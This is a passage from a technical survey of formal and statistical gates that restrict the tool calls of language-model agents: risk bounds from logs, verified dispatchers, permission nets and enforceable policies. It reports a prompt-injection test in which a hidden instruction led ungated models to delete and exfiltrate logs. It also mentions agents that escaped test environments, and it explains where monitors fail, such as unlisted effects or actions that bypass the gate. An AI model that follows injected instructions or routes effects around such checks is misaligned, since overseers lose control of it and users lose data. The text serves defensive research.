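In practice P is unknown, and the logs give only frequencies. They also come from agents that chose their own calls. If an agent gives up on a tool after its first failure, the number of records for that tool depends on the results, and the usual statistics for a sample of fixed size do not apply. The engineer therefore fixes a number n0 for each pair of state and action before looking at the data, and uses exactly the first n0 records. The engineer also lists every state to which the call can lead. The true probabilities then lie within a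 distance β of the logged frequencies, where

```
β = sqrt( (2 / n0) · ln( (2^k - 2) · R / δ ) )

k = number of possible next states for this pair (at least 2)
R = number of pairs of state and action
δ = accepted probability that the bound fails for some pair
```

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If a pair has fewer than n0 records, the method ignores its frequencies and allows any probabilities over the listed next states.

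Take a call that led to harm in 2% of the logged cases and otherwise left the state unchanged, and suppose that β is 0.06. Moving 3 percentage points from "no harm" to "harm" changes both numbers by 0.03, which uses up the whole distance. The worst case is therefore 5% per call:

```
logged frequencies:   harm 0.02    no harm 0.98
worst case:           harm 0.05    no harm 0.95

V_0 = 0
V_k = 0.05 + 0.95 · V_(k-1)
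V_1 = 0.05,  V_2 = 0.0975,  ...,  V_10 = 1 - 0.95^10 = 0.40
```

Over ten calls the bound is about 40%. Treating the 2% as exact gives 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. That may well be the true risk, but 40% is also consistent with the logs. For a single pair with two outcomes and δ = 0.05, a distance of 0.06 requires about 2,050 records. Four times as many would halve the distance, which lowers the worst case to 3.5% per call and the ten-call bound to 30%.

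The main theorem combines these steps to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, the bound holds for every agent that takes only permitted actions. A company can therefore replace one language model with another and keep the bound, as long as the tools, permissions, predicates and definition of harm stay the same. Non-probabilistic proofs about tool dispatchers also treat the agent as arbitrary.

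### Choosing what to forbid

A gate that permits only HALT satisfies any risk limit but is useless. Baheri and Wei's algorithm starts by permitting everything and removes one action in one state at a time until the bound on risk falls below the limit. It favors removals that greatly reduce the risk and affect actions an agent working towards the goal would rarely use. It also tries to keep the goal reachable. Baheri and Wei do not claim that the resulting gate is the least restrictive possible.

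The list of permitted actions depends only on the state, so with a limit of 10%, the gate in the example above has to forbid the call altogether, even though two calls would carry a risk of at most 9.75%. The engineer could permit two calls by adding predicates that count them, but every new predicate multiplies the number of states and leaves fewer records for each state.

Accepting some risk creates a difficulty that did not arise with the water tank. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common type of probabilistic shield, which blocks an action if it raises the risk by more than a set factor, guarantees nothing about the whole run, because small permitted risks add up. The paper also proves that no shield can keep the risk below a limit in every model and still allow every safe policy. In its example, the agent is equally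 likely to reach either of two states, and each state offers a harmless action and one that certainly does harm. If the limit is 50%, a policy that does harm in only one of the two states is safe. A shield that allows both such policies must also allow an agent that does harm whichever state it reaches, with a total risk of 100%.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by requiring the agent to state how it will allocate its risk. Their shield tracks a violation budget, the probability of harm still allowed. With each action, the agent declares how much budget it will have in each possible next state, and the average must not exceed the current budget. In the example of Heck and colleagues, the agent could assign 100% to the first state and 0% to the second, which averages 50%. Under this rule, the shield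 allows every policy that is safe in its model and no others. A language model would have to declare such a split before every call, whereas a fixed list of permitted actions requires no declaration. Like Baheri and Wei, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate probabilities from sampled transitions, but their samples come from a simulator, while Baheri and Wei's come from logs of whatever the agents happened to do.

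### A grid with a known answer

Baheri and Wei compared the bound with the true value on a 7 by 7 grid whose central 3 by 3 block is unsafe. The agent starts in one corner, has 16 moves to reach the opposite corner, and slips with probability 0.16 on each move. Without a gate, the worst agent reaches the unsafe block almost every time.

From 12,000 logged episodes and a limit of 10%, the algorithm produced a gate with a certified risk of 7.2%. The exact worst-case risk was 0.9%. An adversary playing the worst permitted policy reached the block in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes, while a competent agent and a random one almost never did. The bound was therefore valid but about eight times too high, and this caution led the gate to forbid half of all state-action pairs. It would have forbidden a quarter if the method could have used all the records instead of the first n0 for each pair.

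They repeated the construction with 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sizes, 2,500 and 12,000 episodes. The true risk stayed below both the certificate and the limit every time.

### The file-system sandbox

The second environment has the tools read, chmod (which changes permissions), write, delete, send and HALT. The task is to make an authorised change to a production file after getting confirmation, which each read supplies with probability 0.5. An agent can do harm in two ways. It can use chmod to get into production before it has confirmation and then write or delete there, or it can delete files elsewhere and then send data out.

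The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did either. Baheri and Wei built five gates from these logs, with a risk limit of 5%:

| Gate | Certified risk | Harm by an adversary | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids every pair with fewer than 10 records | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate of the probabilities | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Logged frequencies taken as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
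| Certificate for the logged agent only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Confidence sets | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

A competent agent completed the task 99% of the time behind each gate. The gate that treated the frequencies as exact assigned the harmful routes zero probability because they had never occurred, so it certified zero risk and let an adversary through every time. The gate with confidence sets forbade about four of the 96 pairs. It had no records of the dangerous calls, so it used the worst case for them and blocked them.

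"The worst" here means the worst result the engineer has listed. The list supplies the information about hazards that the logs lacked. Listing extra results only loosens the bound, but leaving out a possible one breaks the guarantee. For example, if nobody lists that a write can replace a script that later deletes files, the gate treats the write as safe.

Seven agents then ran behind the same gate: the scripted one and three small language models from 2024, Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each with and without random sampling. Each agent ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of them the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When the gate refused a call, the model could try again, and the fourth refusal in a row ended the episode.

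| Agent | Unsafe, no gate | Unsafe, gate | Success, no gate | Success, gate | Refusals per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0.0 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.0 |
| 3 billion | 78.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 20.7% | 0.0% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |
| 7 billion, random sampling | 21.3% | 0.0% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 6.1 |

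None of the seven agents did harm in any of the 1,050 episodes with the gate. For a single agent, 150 episodes without harm show with 95% confidence that its rate of harm is at most 2%.

Without the gate, the largest model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. The gate stopped these attacks by blocking the deletion. The mid-sized model did better with the gate because it tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation, and when the gate refused the change, it went back and asked. The smallest model always began with the forbidden chmod and never finished the task.

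These results do not show how the method works for stronger agents with hundreds of tools. The theorem covers an agent of any ability, but a more capable agent is more likely to find a call with an effect that the engineer's list omits.

### A test for missing predicates

The first assumption can fail unnoticed. If the engineer leaves out the predicate for confirmation, agents with and without confirmation are in the same state, even though the same write is authorised with confirmation and harmful without it.

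Baheri and Wei test for this by checking whether the next state still depends on the previous state once the current state and action are known. If it does, the predicates have lost information. They found no dependence in any of the 160 pairs with enough data on the grid, or in 15 pairs in the sandbox. When they deleted the confirmation predicate, they found a dependence in 4 of the 7 pairs they could test.

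Passing the test proves little, because the test covers only the pairs that agents visited and cannot detect dependence on events further back. Looking further back takes more data, and when they added the previous action to the comparison, no pair on the grid had enough records left to test. They conclude that the test can refute a set of predicates but never certify one.

They also prove a limit on how much a small violation raises the bound. If the probabilities for the same state and action differ by at most η between transcripts, the bound rises by at most Tη/2 over T calls. For ten calls, an η of 0.01 can add 5 percentage points, which is the whole risk limit in the sandbox. The largest difference they measured there was 0.08. Chance alone can produce a difference of 0.20 with so little data, so this is not evidence of a violation, but the logs are also not enough to establish that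 η is small enough to ignore.

### Predicates that need judgement

A program can detect a delete from the record of calls, but deciding whether a reply amounts to approval, or whether a file contains customer data, requires interpreting language. *MENTOR* (2026) points out that deterministic gates cannot interpret natural-language tool outputs, and pairs such a gate with a labeller that turns the outputs into facts. If the labeller is wrong, the gate works from the wrong state.

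Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, attach probabilities to the predicates. In their example, an agent redacts a.txt, merges the result with b.txt and wants to send the merged file to an outside company. A classifier gives a 90% probability that a.txt is sensitive and 20% for b.txt, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The merged file is sensitive if b.txt is, or if a.txt is and the redaction failed:

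```
errors independent:  0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09,   0.09 + 0.2 - 0.09 · 0.2 = 0.272
worst case:          min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1,          0.1 + 0.2     = 0.300
```

In the worst case, the redaction fails only on sensitive files, and never when b.txt is also sensitive. A rule that blocks at 30% would stop the transfer under the worst-case calculation but allow it under the calculation that assumes independence. The difference can be much larger in long chains. If an agent runs a redaction tool with a 10% failure rate twice on one file, assuming independence gives a failure rate of 1%. But a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again, so the true rate may still be 10%.

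The exact worst case takes exponentially long to compute, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that never falls below it. On 197 sequences of shell commands with a threshold of 20%, the approximation blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was too high, while a simulation that assumed independence blocked 60% of them. They generated the classifier probabilities at random, so the experiment measures how well the methods calculate risk and provides no evidence about real leaks. They also assume that an attacker cannot influence the classifier's errors, which is doubtful when the attacker writes the text that the classifier reads.

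### ProbGuard: predicting a violation

A gate like Baheri and Wei's limits what any agent can do. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts what one particular agent will do. It also maps situations to lists of truth values, but its Markov chain has no separate actions. The chain records how often one state followed another while the agent was running, so its probabilities depend on that agent's behavior, and a new agent needs a new chain.

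One example in ProbGuard is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The predicates are "stove on", "agent in kitchen" and "time limit exceeded". In the traces, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those cases the stove was on in the next state, which gives a transition probability of 16.85%. From the whole chain, ProbGuard computes the probability that the robot will never reach the unsafe state, and it intervenes when this falls below a threshold θ. It can stop the agent, or add a warning to the model's prompt and let it continue.

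Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on simulated household tasks:

| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping at the strict threshold prevented nearly all the harm, but it also kept most of the work from getting done. The warning reduced completed tasks by one fifth and unsafe outcomes by about two thirds, but the model could ignore it.

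ProbGuard also monitored Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. Some traffic rules have deadlines, such as stopping within a certain time after the light turns yellow. For these, a small machine counts down and enters an error state when the time runs out, and ProbGuard computes the probability of reaching that state. With θ = 0.3, it warned before the violation in all seven scenarios and raised no false alarms on safe drives. The warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, but in three scenarios they came less than a second ahead, which leaves little time to react. With θ = 0.7, the longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

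ProbGuard has a statistical guarantee that, with enough traces, the learned chain's predictions are close to the true probabilities. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 traces, but the experiments used 30 per task. In the driving tests, the chain gives a probability of zero to any transition that never occurred in the traces, because the safer estimate would need an impractical number of them. The file-system gate that treated logged frequencies as exact failed because it made the same assumption. Even with enough traces, the guarantee covers only errors from limited data, not errors from predicates that omit something the future depends on.

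## A tool dispatcher proved safe for any agent output

Baheri and Wei's risk bound assumes that the program implementing the gate works as intended. This assumption can be checked, because a gate is an ordinary program with named variables, and the proof methods used for the withdrawal program apply to it. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, applied them to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. An agent framework runs a language model in a loop, and its dispatcher carries out or refuses each action the model requests. Moon and Varshney gave a computer-checked proof that PocketFlow's dispatcher follows a fixed policy whatever the agent requests.

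### An agent that may return any value

The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers write statements about their code alongside it, and the verifier tries to prove them for every possible input. Dafny proves loop invariants in the same two steps used in the proof about the withdrawal program.

Dafny can also represent a value that the program does not control. The "havoc" assignment `a := *` gives a variable an arbitrary value of the right type, as *Statements*, a chapter of the Dafny manual, explains. This program lets an unknown agent choose how much to withdraw:

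```
// balance >= 0 at this point
var a: int := *;              // the agent's choice
if 0 <= a <= balance {
  balance := balance - a;
}
assert balance >= 0;
```

The verifier has to prove the assertion on the last line for every integer a. The proof uses the guard and no fact about the agent, so it holds for a hostile agent as well as a careful one. But it guarantees only what the assertion states. If the guard were just `a <= balance`, the proof would still succeed, although an agent that returned −50 would raise the balance from 100 to 150.

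Moon and Varshney also represent the language model as a procedure that has no body and returns a value of type `Action`. A typed action takes one of a fixed set of forms, each with its own arguments, and PocketFlow's interface has four forms. Since the procedure has no body, the verifier can assume nothing about the result except its type, so the proof does not use the model's weights, training or prompt.

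### Boundary events and the policy

A boundary event is what the dispatcher does to the outside world in one step, such as reading a file. When the dispatcher refuses an action, the step produces an event with no effect. Each step then has four parts:

```
s --(a, e)--> s'

s   state of the dispatcher before the step
a   action returned by the agent
e   boundary event
s'  state after the step
```

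A policy Π is a predicate on these four parts. Moon and Varshney's policy for PocketFlow has three clauses:

- The dispatcher reads a file only if its path lies under the configured workspace folder.
- It calls a tool only if the tool is on a list.
- It takes a further step only while the number of steps is within a limit.

If the folder is `/work` and the list contains only "search", a request to read `/work/notes.txt` leads to a read event, while a request to call "deploy" leads to an event with no effect. The first clause compares the recorded path with the folder's path. The proof does not model the file system, so it does not establish which file the operating system then opens.

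All three clauses are safety properties. Refusing is always possible and never breaks the policy, so the unsafe region contains only the error states. The dispatcher therefore does not have to look ahead, unlike the shield for the water tank.

### Refinement and the soundness theorem

The proof compares two transition systems, an implementation that describes how the dispatcher works and a simpler abstract model that describes which behaviour is safe. Refinement means the model can match everything the implementation does. To state this exactly, Moon and Varshney use one relation that pairs model states with implementation states and another that pairs their events. For example, an implementation might store the agent's current task, a history and a step counter, while the model stores only the counter. Two states would correspond if their counters were equal.

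The implementation refines the model if three conditions hold:

```
R1  The two starting states correspond.

R2  If s_M and s_I correspond and the implementation can take the step
    s_I --(a, e_I)--> s_I', then the model can take a step
    s_M --(a, e_M)--> s_M' with the same action a,
    a corresponding event and a corresponding end state.

R3  If the model's step satisfies the model's policy, the matching step
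    of the implementation satisfies the implementation's policy.
```

The soundness theorem also assumes that every step of the model satisfies the model's policy for every possible sequence of actions. It concludes that every step of the implementation satisfies the implementation's policy, whichever agent chooses the actions.

To see why, take any agent and any run of the implementation.

1. The starting states correspond, by R1.
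2. The agent returns its first action and the implementation takes a step. By R2, the model can take a matching step with the same action, and the two end states correspond.
3. The same argument applies to the second action, and so on. The result is a run of the model with exactly the agent's sequence of actions.
4. The model satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions, including this one.
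5. By R3, each step of the implementation satisfies its policy as well.

The agent appears in this argument only as a list of actions, so how it chooses them makes no difference. An agent that acts at random still produces some list on each run, and the theorem covers every list.

Under R2, the implementation may do less than the model allows, but the model must be able to match everything the implementation does.

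Dafny proves both the assumption about the model and the refinement by induction. As with the withdrawal program, the policy alone is too weak an invariant, so the PocketFlow invariant also needs clauses about the dispatcher's bookkeeping, such as one requiring the history's length to agree with the step counter.

### Proof times, and a clause about an empty list

A PocketFlow program is a graph of nodes, and the current action selects the edge that the dispatcher follows to the next node. Moon and Varshney checked two such programs, an agent that reads files and one that retrieves documents before it answers. Dafny proved every obligation, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path from node to node. The 2017 proofs about aircraft networks took hours because they had to cover the network itself. The dispatcher proofs don't include the language model, so a larger model would not make them take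 longer.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, using between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens per run. A model that reads a program while specifying it may just describe what the program does, and the program would trivially satisfy that specification. Moon and Varshney therefore had the pipeline write the safety property from a description of the interface and a fixed template, without access to the code. They also ran a version with access for comparison.

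Before the final proof, each specification had to pass three checks. Dafny had to accept its syntax and types within 30 seconds. The proof had to fail when the pipeline stripped the invariant down to almost nothing, because a specification that could still be proved would be too weak. The proof also had to fail when a language model inserted a plausible mistake.

Every specification passed, including one with a clause that restricted nothing. The document agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list, but the template had no variables for documents. It had a variable `tool_calls`, for the tools called so far, and a list `allowed_tools`. The pipeline without access to the code recorded each document in `tool_calls`, which gave the right rule despite the variable's name. The pipeline with access never changed `tool_calls`, which stayed empty. The clause "every entry in `tool_calls`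 is in `allowed_tools`" was therefore always true, and no clause restricted which documents the agent could read.

The three checks missed this because they test the invariant about the dispatcher's bookkeeping, not each clause of the policy. Moon and Varshney propose another check, that the variable in each clause has at least one entry in some reachable state. This would catch a variable that is always empty, but a clause can be too weak even when its variable has entries.

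*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) measured how common weak specifications are in ordinary Java code. Six language models wrote specifications for 782 short Java methods, and a verifier checked that each method met its specification. A verifier accepts the postcondition "true" for any method, since a postcondition only has to hold when the method returns. Of the 14,936 specifications that the verifier accepted, including some from two older tools, 22.7% had no postcondition. Only 35.6% held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

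One accepted specification was for a method that swaps upper and lower case. For a lower-case letter, the specification required only that the result be some capital letter, so a method that turned every lower-case letter into Q would also have passed. The share without a postcondition was 35.7% for one family of prompts and 2.6% for another.

### Why the action type must be narrow

The theorem covers every value of the action type, but a policy can only refer to what the actions and events contain. Compare three possible actions:

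| Action | Boundary event | What a policy can require |
|---|---|---|
| read(path) | a read at that path | the path is in the workspace |
| delete(path) | a deletion at that path | the path is not in production |
| shell(command) | a command ran | the shell is on the list |

A shell command can be an arbitrary program, and no algorithm can decide from the text of an arbitrary program whether it will ever delete a file. If the dispatcher offers a shell and the list permits it, the proof still holds, but it establishes only that a permitted tool ran. Moon and Varshney therefore argue that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow an interface the framework's author chooses.

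PocketFlow's own policy has a milder form of this problem. Its second clause checks which tool the agent calls but not the arguments. If "delete" is on the list, the agent may delete anything the tool can delete. A stricter policy could also check the arguments, because the theorem allows any predicate on them.

Narrow interfaces add overhead, because an agent must make separate calls to a fixed catalogue of tools, while a shell can do many things in one step. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compares both with a third design, in which the model writes a short program that can loop over and combine the catalogue's functions in a runtime without a shell. Each effect is still a call to a function that the deployer authorised, so a dispatcher could check it as a typed action. Nobody has tested Moon and Varshney's method on an interface as large as such a catalogue. The method needs more proof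 cases for more kinds of action, and PocketFlow has four kinds, while larger frameworks can have dozens.

### Every effect through the interface

The theorem is about modelled events. To apply it to a running agent, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity, meaning that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the typed interface and appears in the model as a boundary event. Dafny cannot prove this, because it depends on the computer that runs the dispatcher. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that AI companies disclosed in 2026 that agents had left their test environments.

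Computer security has long called this assumption complete mediation. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states it as a condition of its machine-checked definitions, in which the model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through a monitor that decides one request at a time. If an agent makes several calls in parallel, the software has to put them in some order before they reach the monitor.

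The proof also assumes there are no errors in Dafny's verifier, in the compiler that produces the Python code that runs, or in the relations between the model and the implementation. The model leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults. Moon and Varshney recommend running the dispatcher inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits damage if something below the interface fails.

The code that turns the language model's text into an action needs less trust. If it misreads the text and returns the wrong action, the policy still holds, because the proof covers every action of the type.

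Bhattarai and Vu (2026) state a similar theorem, without machine checking, in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. If a gate is deterministic, contains no language model, is correctly implemented and every action passes through it, then nothing a language model writes can cause a forbidden action. This follows almost directly from the assumptions. The Dafny proof shows by machine-checked argument that a particular dispatcher is correctly implemented, rather than assuming it, but both results assume that every action passes through the gate.

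Permitted actions can still cause harm. Bhattarai and Vu give the example of a user who is allowed to send emails and sends a harmful one. Moon and Varshney likewise exclude truthfulness and deception, which depend on what the agent's words mean.

### Permissions that an action uses up

PocketFlow's dispatcher checks each tool against a fixed list, so a permission lasts for the whole run. But an approval for one deployment should expire once the agent has used it. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) models such permissions with a Petri net, a transition system whose state, called the marking, is the number of marks in each of a set of places. Each transition takes marks from some places and adds marks to others, and it can occur only if the marks it needs are there.

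In their main example, a human approval adds one mark to the place "approved" and a deployment removes one:

```
marks in "approved" = initial marks + approvals - deployments >= 0
```

The number of deployments can therefore never exceed the number of approvals, which can be proved from the structure of the net without searching its states. A flag that records "approved" would stay true after the first deployment and allow another. A finite state machine can count approvals only up to a limit fixed in advance, whereas one place in the net can count any number. An approval mark can also carry a fingerprint of the software that the person approved, so that the agent cannot use it to deploy something else.

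The harness allows an action only if it passes four checks:

1. The interface can match the request to a transition of the net.
2. A validator accepts the arguments.
3. The marks that the transition needs are present.
4. A supervisor, computed in advance, permits the transition in the current marking.

Rules about permissions that run out are easy to get wrong. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, give an example in which an agent may delete A once and B once, and the program checks B's permission before A's. If someone widens B's permission to cover either object, deleting A uses up that permission. The agent can then no longer delete B, which is a legitimate task, but it can delete A a second time, which is forbidden. They therefore treat safety and the preservation of legitimate tasks as separate properties, and check both with a program partly verified in the proof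 language Lean. Like Moon and Varshney, they assume that every relevant effect passes through a modelled endpoint.

### Events that the harness cannot refuse

The harness cannot block some events. Gu and Zhu's release agent deploys software, and an incident can freeze all releases at any moment. The error states are markings in which a release went live during a freeze. Once a deployment has started, the infrastructure completes it without further input from the agent, so an incident between start and completion leads to an error state.

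Deployments under way are therefore in the unsafe region, like the balance of 40 on the evening before the fee. Gu and Zhu compute this region with a method like the one used for the water tank's shield. Their algorithm also removes markings from which the task can no longer finish. The supervisor then permits an action only if it leads to one of the remaining markings.

| Release process | Can the harness stop a deployment from completing? | Reachable markings | Error markings | Unsafe region | Can the agent deploy? |
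|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | assumed yes | 30 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| One step | no | 30 | 2 | 4 | no |
| Two steps | no | 32 | 2 | 2 | yes |

The process in the first row is unrealistic. In the second, every deployment under way is unsafe, so a safe supervisor can never let one start. The third adds a separate "publish" step that the harness can refuse during a freeze. The flaw in the one-step version is in the release process itself, so no rules for the agent could have fixed it.

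A refused agent can try again, and every attempt takes another call to the language model. Gu and Zhu show that the most permissive safe supervisor can therefore need many more calls than a stricter one. Suppose an agent enters a side branch with probability 0.5 and otherwise finishes directly, and that inside the branch it requests a forbidden action 99% of the time. A supervisor that allows the branch needs 51 calls on average, while one that refuses it at the start needs 2. The calculation assumes that refusals do not change what the agent requests. If they do, the estimated number of calls is wrong, but the system remains safe.

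### Four assumptions, none of which can be dropped

The computed supervisor keeps the net out of its error markings. Gu and Zhu prove that the real system also stays safe if four assumptions hold. The proof is again an induction over steps, in which the marking continues to describe the real system. For each assumption, they give a case in which it alone fails and the system can reach an unsafe state. The fourth has two parts, so there are five cases:

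| Assumption | Case in which it alone fails |
|---|---|
| The initial marking describes the real starting state | The net starts with an approval that nobody gave |
| Each transition matches what happens in the real system | The interface treats the deletion of the production database as the deletion of a test copy |
| Every marking outside the error set describes a safe real state | The error set omits credential leaks |
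| Every consequential action passes through the harness | The deployment service carries out an action that the harness never checked |
| The harness registers every outside event | An incident freezes releases, but the harness receives no report and allows a release |

A sandbox can enforce the rule about actions, but not the one about events, which depends on other systems reporting promptly. Gu and Zhu suggest that the harness check a freeze's status with its source before allowing a release. They think the interface, which the second assumption covers, is the part most prone to error. Moon and Varshney's machine-checked proof covers a similar correspondence between their model and the dispatcher's state machine, but their policy includes no outside events.

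The guarantee covers which actions occur, in what order and how often. The net can still permit a deployment with a harmful change that a reviewer missed, or a message that contains a secret, because it does not represent such facts. Only the validator's check of the arguments could stop these actions, and Gu and Zhu do not analyse the validator.

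## Payment and email rules that a gate can enforce

The proofs about PocketFlow and the Petri net start from a policy that someone has already chosen, and they leave open which policies a gate could enforce at all. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies this question using an assistant that sends email and transfers money for a user. The assistant has three rules:

- It never emails personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
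- It never transfers more than a fixed amount to one recipient in one day.
- It sends nothing after the user has revoked its access.

A gate can enforce the transfer cap and the revocation rule exactly. The email rule depends on whether a text contains personal data. No fixed procedure can determine this reliably, so a gate for this rule will make mistakes.

### Monitors, edit automata and gates

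Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can do nothing but watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to act on a finite run, and any other property has some violations that cannot be detected from any finite run.

In 2005 Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described a stronger device, the edit automaton, which can also hold actions back and release them later. The rule "a confirmation eventually follows every payment" is a liveness property, so it has no bad prefix. An edit automaton enforces it by buffering each payment until the confirmation arrives, then releasing both. If the confirmation never arrives, the payment never goes out, and the rule holds.

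Ray's gate has no buffer. It allows an action, blocks it or replaces it with another, and nobody can take back a payment that has gone out. This model suits most agents, which normally wait for the result of one call before making the next. A gate that held back a payment could also delay the confirmation the agent is waiting for.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

Ray sets two requirements for a gate. It must be sound, meaning that the actions it lets through never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning that it changes nothing when everything the agent proposes complies with the rule, so a gate that blocks everything does not qualify.

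Ray's theorem covers every policy that permits at least one run. A gate can meet both requirements exactly when the policy is a safety property and a program can decide whether a finite run is a bad prefix. If the gate must be a particular kind of machine, that kind of machine must be able to recognise the good prefixes, meaning the runs that contain no violation so far.

One direction of the proof constructs the gate, which runs the machine that recognises good prefixes alongside the agent and blocks any action that would take the machine into its error state. The machine therefore never reaches that state, and a compliant agent never proposes an action that leads there.

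For the other direction, suppose that a gate meets both requirements for a policy that is not a safety property.

1. Some run x breaks the policy, although every finite beginning of x is also the beginning of a run that complies.
2. The agent proposes the first action of x. The gate cannot tell x from a compliant run that starts the same way, so transparency forces it to allow the action.
3. The same holds for the second action and for every later one.
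4. The gate therefore allows all of x, which breaks the policy, so it was not sound.

A payment followed by nothing breaks the confirmation rule, but the gate cannot prevent this. It has to allow the payment because "pay, confirm" complies, and it can do nothing afterwards if the confirmation never comes. Ray shows that a gate that makes random choices has the same limitation.

It remains to show that the gate can be used to decide whether a finite run is good. A good run has a compliant continuation, so the gate allows every action in it. In a bad run, the gate must block the action that first makes the run bad. We can therefore test any finite run by feeding it to the gate.

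A bank can replace the confirmation rule with a stricter one, "no payment without an earlier confirmation", which is a safety property. If the confirmation has to come afterwards, a monitor can only report that it is missing. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) treats such a duty as pending during the session and as violated if the session ends without the required response.

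The theorem assumes that refusing an action is always safe. That assumption fails for Gu and Zhu's deployments, which finish by themselves once started. The theorem also covers only policies defined on individual runs, which excludes requirements that compare runs.

### The transfer cap as a machine with counters

To enforce the cap, the gate has to remember how much each recipient has received. A finite-state machine cannot do this because there is no limit on the number of recipients. A register automaton, which is a finite-state machine with a few registers for storing and comparing values such as names, can remember a recipient but cannot add up amounts. Ray therefore adds counters, one for each key that appears in the run. For the cap, a key is a recipient together with a day:

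```
state:   spent[k, d]   total sent to recipient k on day d, initially 0
         revoked       initially false

transfer(k, v, d):   if spent[k, d] + v > cap   -> error
                     otherwise   spent[k, d] := spent[k, d] + v
revoke:              revoked := true
send:                if revoked                 -> error
```

With a daily cap of 100, the gate allows a transfer of 60 to Anna on Monday, refuses a second transfer of 60, and then allows one of 40. On Tuesday a new counter starts at 0. The gate needs to store only the counters that transfers have changed.

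The amount Anna has received is a named variable in the gate, so the facts this rule needs are labelled, unlike the neural network's internal state. Xiao and colleagues use the same idea in their definition of an agent session. Its state consists of the events so far, a table of facts such as the caller's identity, and a set of counters, and it includes nothing from inside the model.

The machine works correctly only if the values it receives are correct. The day must come from a trusted clock, because an agent that could choose the day could start a new counter at any time. Ray also requires amounts to be whole numbers of at least zero, since a negative transfer would lower the counter. The machine counts two accounts that belong to the same person as two recipients unless something links them.

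### Checking a set of rules before use

A company might want to know in advance whether a set of rules can ever block an action. The PocketFlow clause about an empty list, for example, could never block anything. For a rule written as a state machine, the company can check whether the error state is reachable.

Ray proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a rule can block something if the rule's machine has two counters that can go up, go down and be compared with zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer. Ray builds a rule whose machine carries out one instruction of a given program each time the agent performs an action called "tick", and enters the error state when the program halts. The rule can block something exactly when the program halts, and whether it halts is undecidable, as in Akintunde and colleagues' proof about neural agents. A gate could still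 enforce the rule easily, because it only has to carry out one instruction per action.

The question becomes decidable under three restrictions. Counters may only go up, the machine may compare them only with constants, and an action may read or change only the counters for the key it names, apart from a fixed set of global counters. A program can then find the answer using an amount of memory that is polynomial in the size of the rules. Two observations make this possible:

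- With a cap of 100, every total above 100 has the same effect, because a counter that never goes down cannot return below the cap. It is enough to distinguish 102 values: 0 to 100 and "more than 100".
- If some run breaks the cap, it does so for one recipient on one day. After deleting all other transfers, the remaining run still breaks the cap, so it is enough to check a single counter.

Because of these restrictions, the machine starts a new counter each day and never resets an old one. Comparing two counters would bring back the undecidable case, since the difference between two counters that only go up can go up and down. The rule "no more deployments than approvals" needs such a comparison. Giving each approval its own number avoids it, because each number is then a key that the agent can use only once.

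Authentication before access, rate limits and spending caps all fit within the restrictions.

### Judging whether an email contains personal data

The gate can use ordinary code to check whether a recipient is on the approved list. To check the text of the email, it needs a judge, usually a language model, which gives the email a risk score between 0 and 1. The gate blocks the email if the score reaches a threshold θ. Lowering θ reduces misses (violations the gate lets through) but increases false blocks (permitted emails it stops).

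For each accepted miss rate, there is a minimum rate of false blocks that no rule using the same information can go below. Ray derives this minimum from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. Small miss rates also add up over repeated attempts, as the risk per call did in Baheri and Wei's bound.

There is a simple way to choose θ so that the miss rate stays below a target δ. Collect n violations and sort their scores. A new violation from the same source is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 positions among them, so it scores below the kth smallest with probability at most k/(n + 1). The threshold is therefore the kth smallest score, where

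```
k = (n + 1) · δ,  rounded down
```

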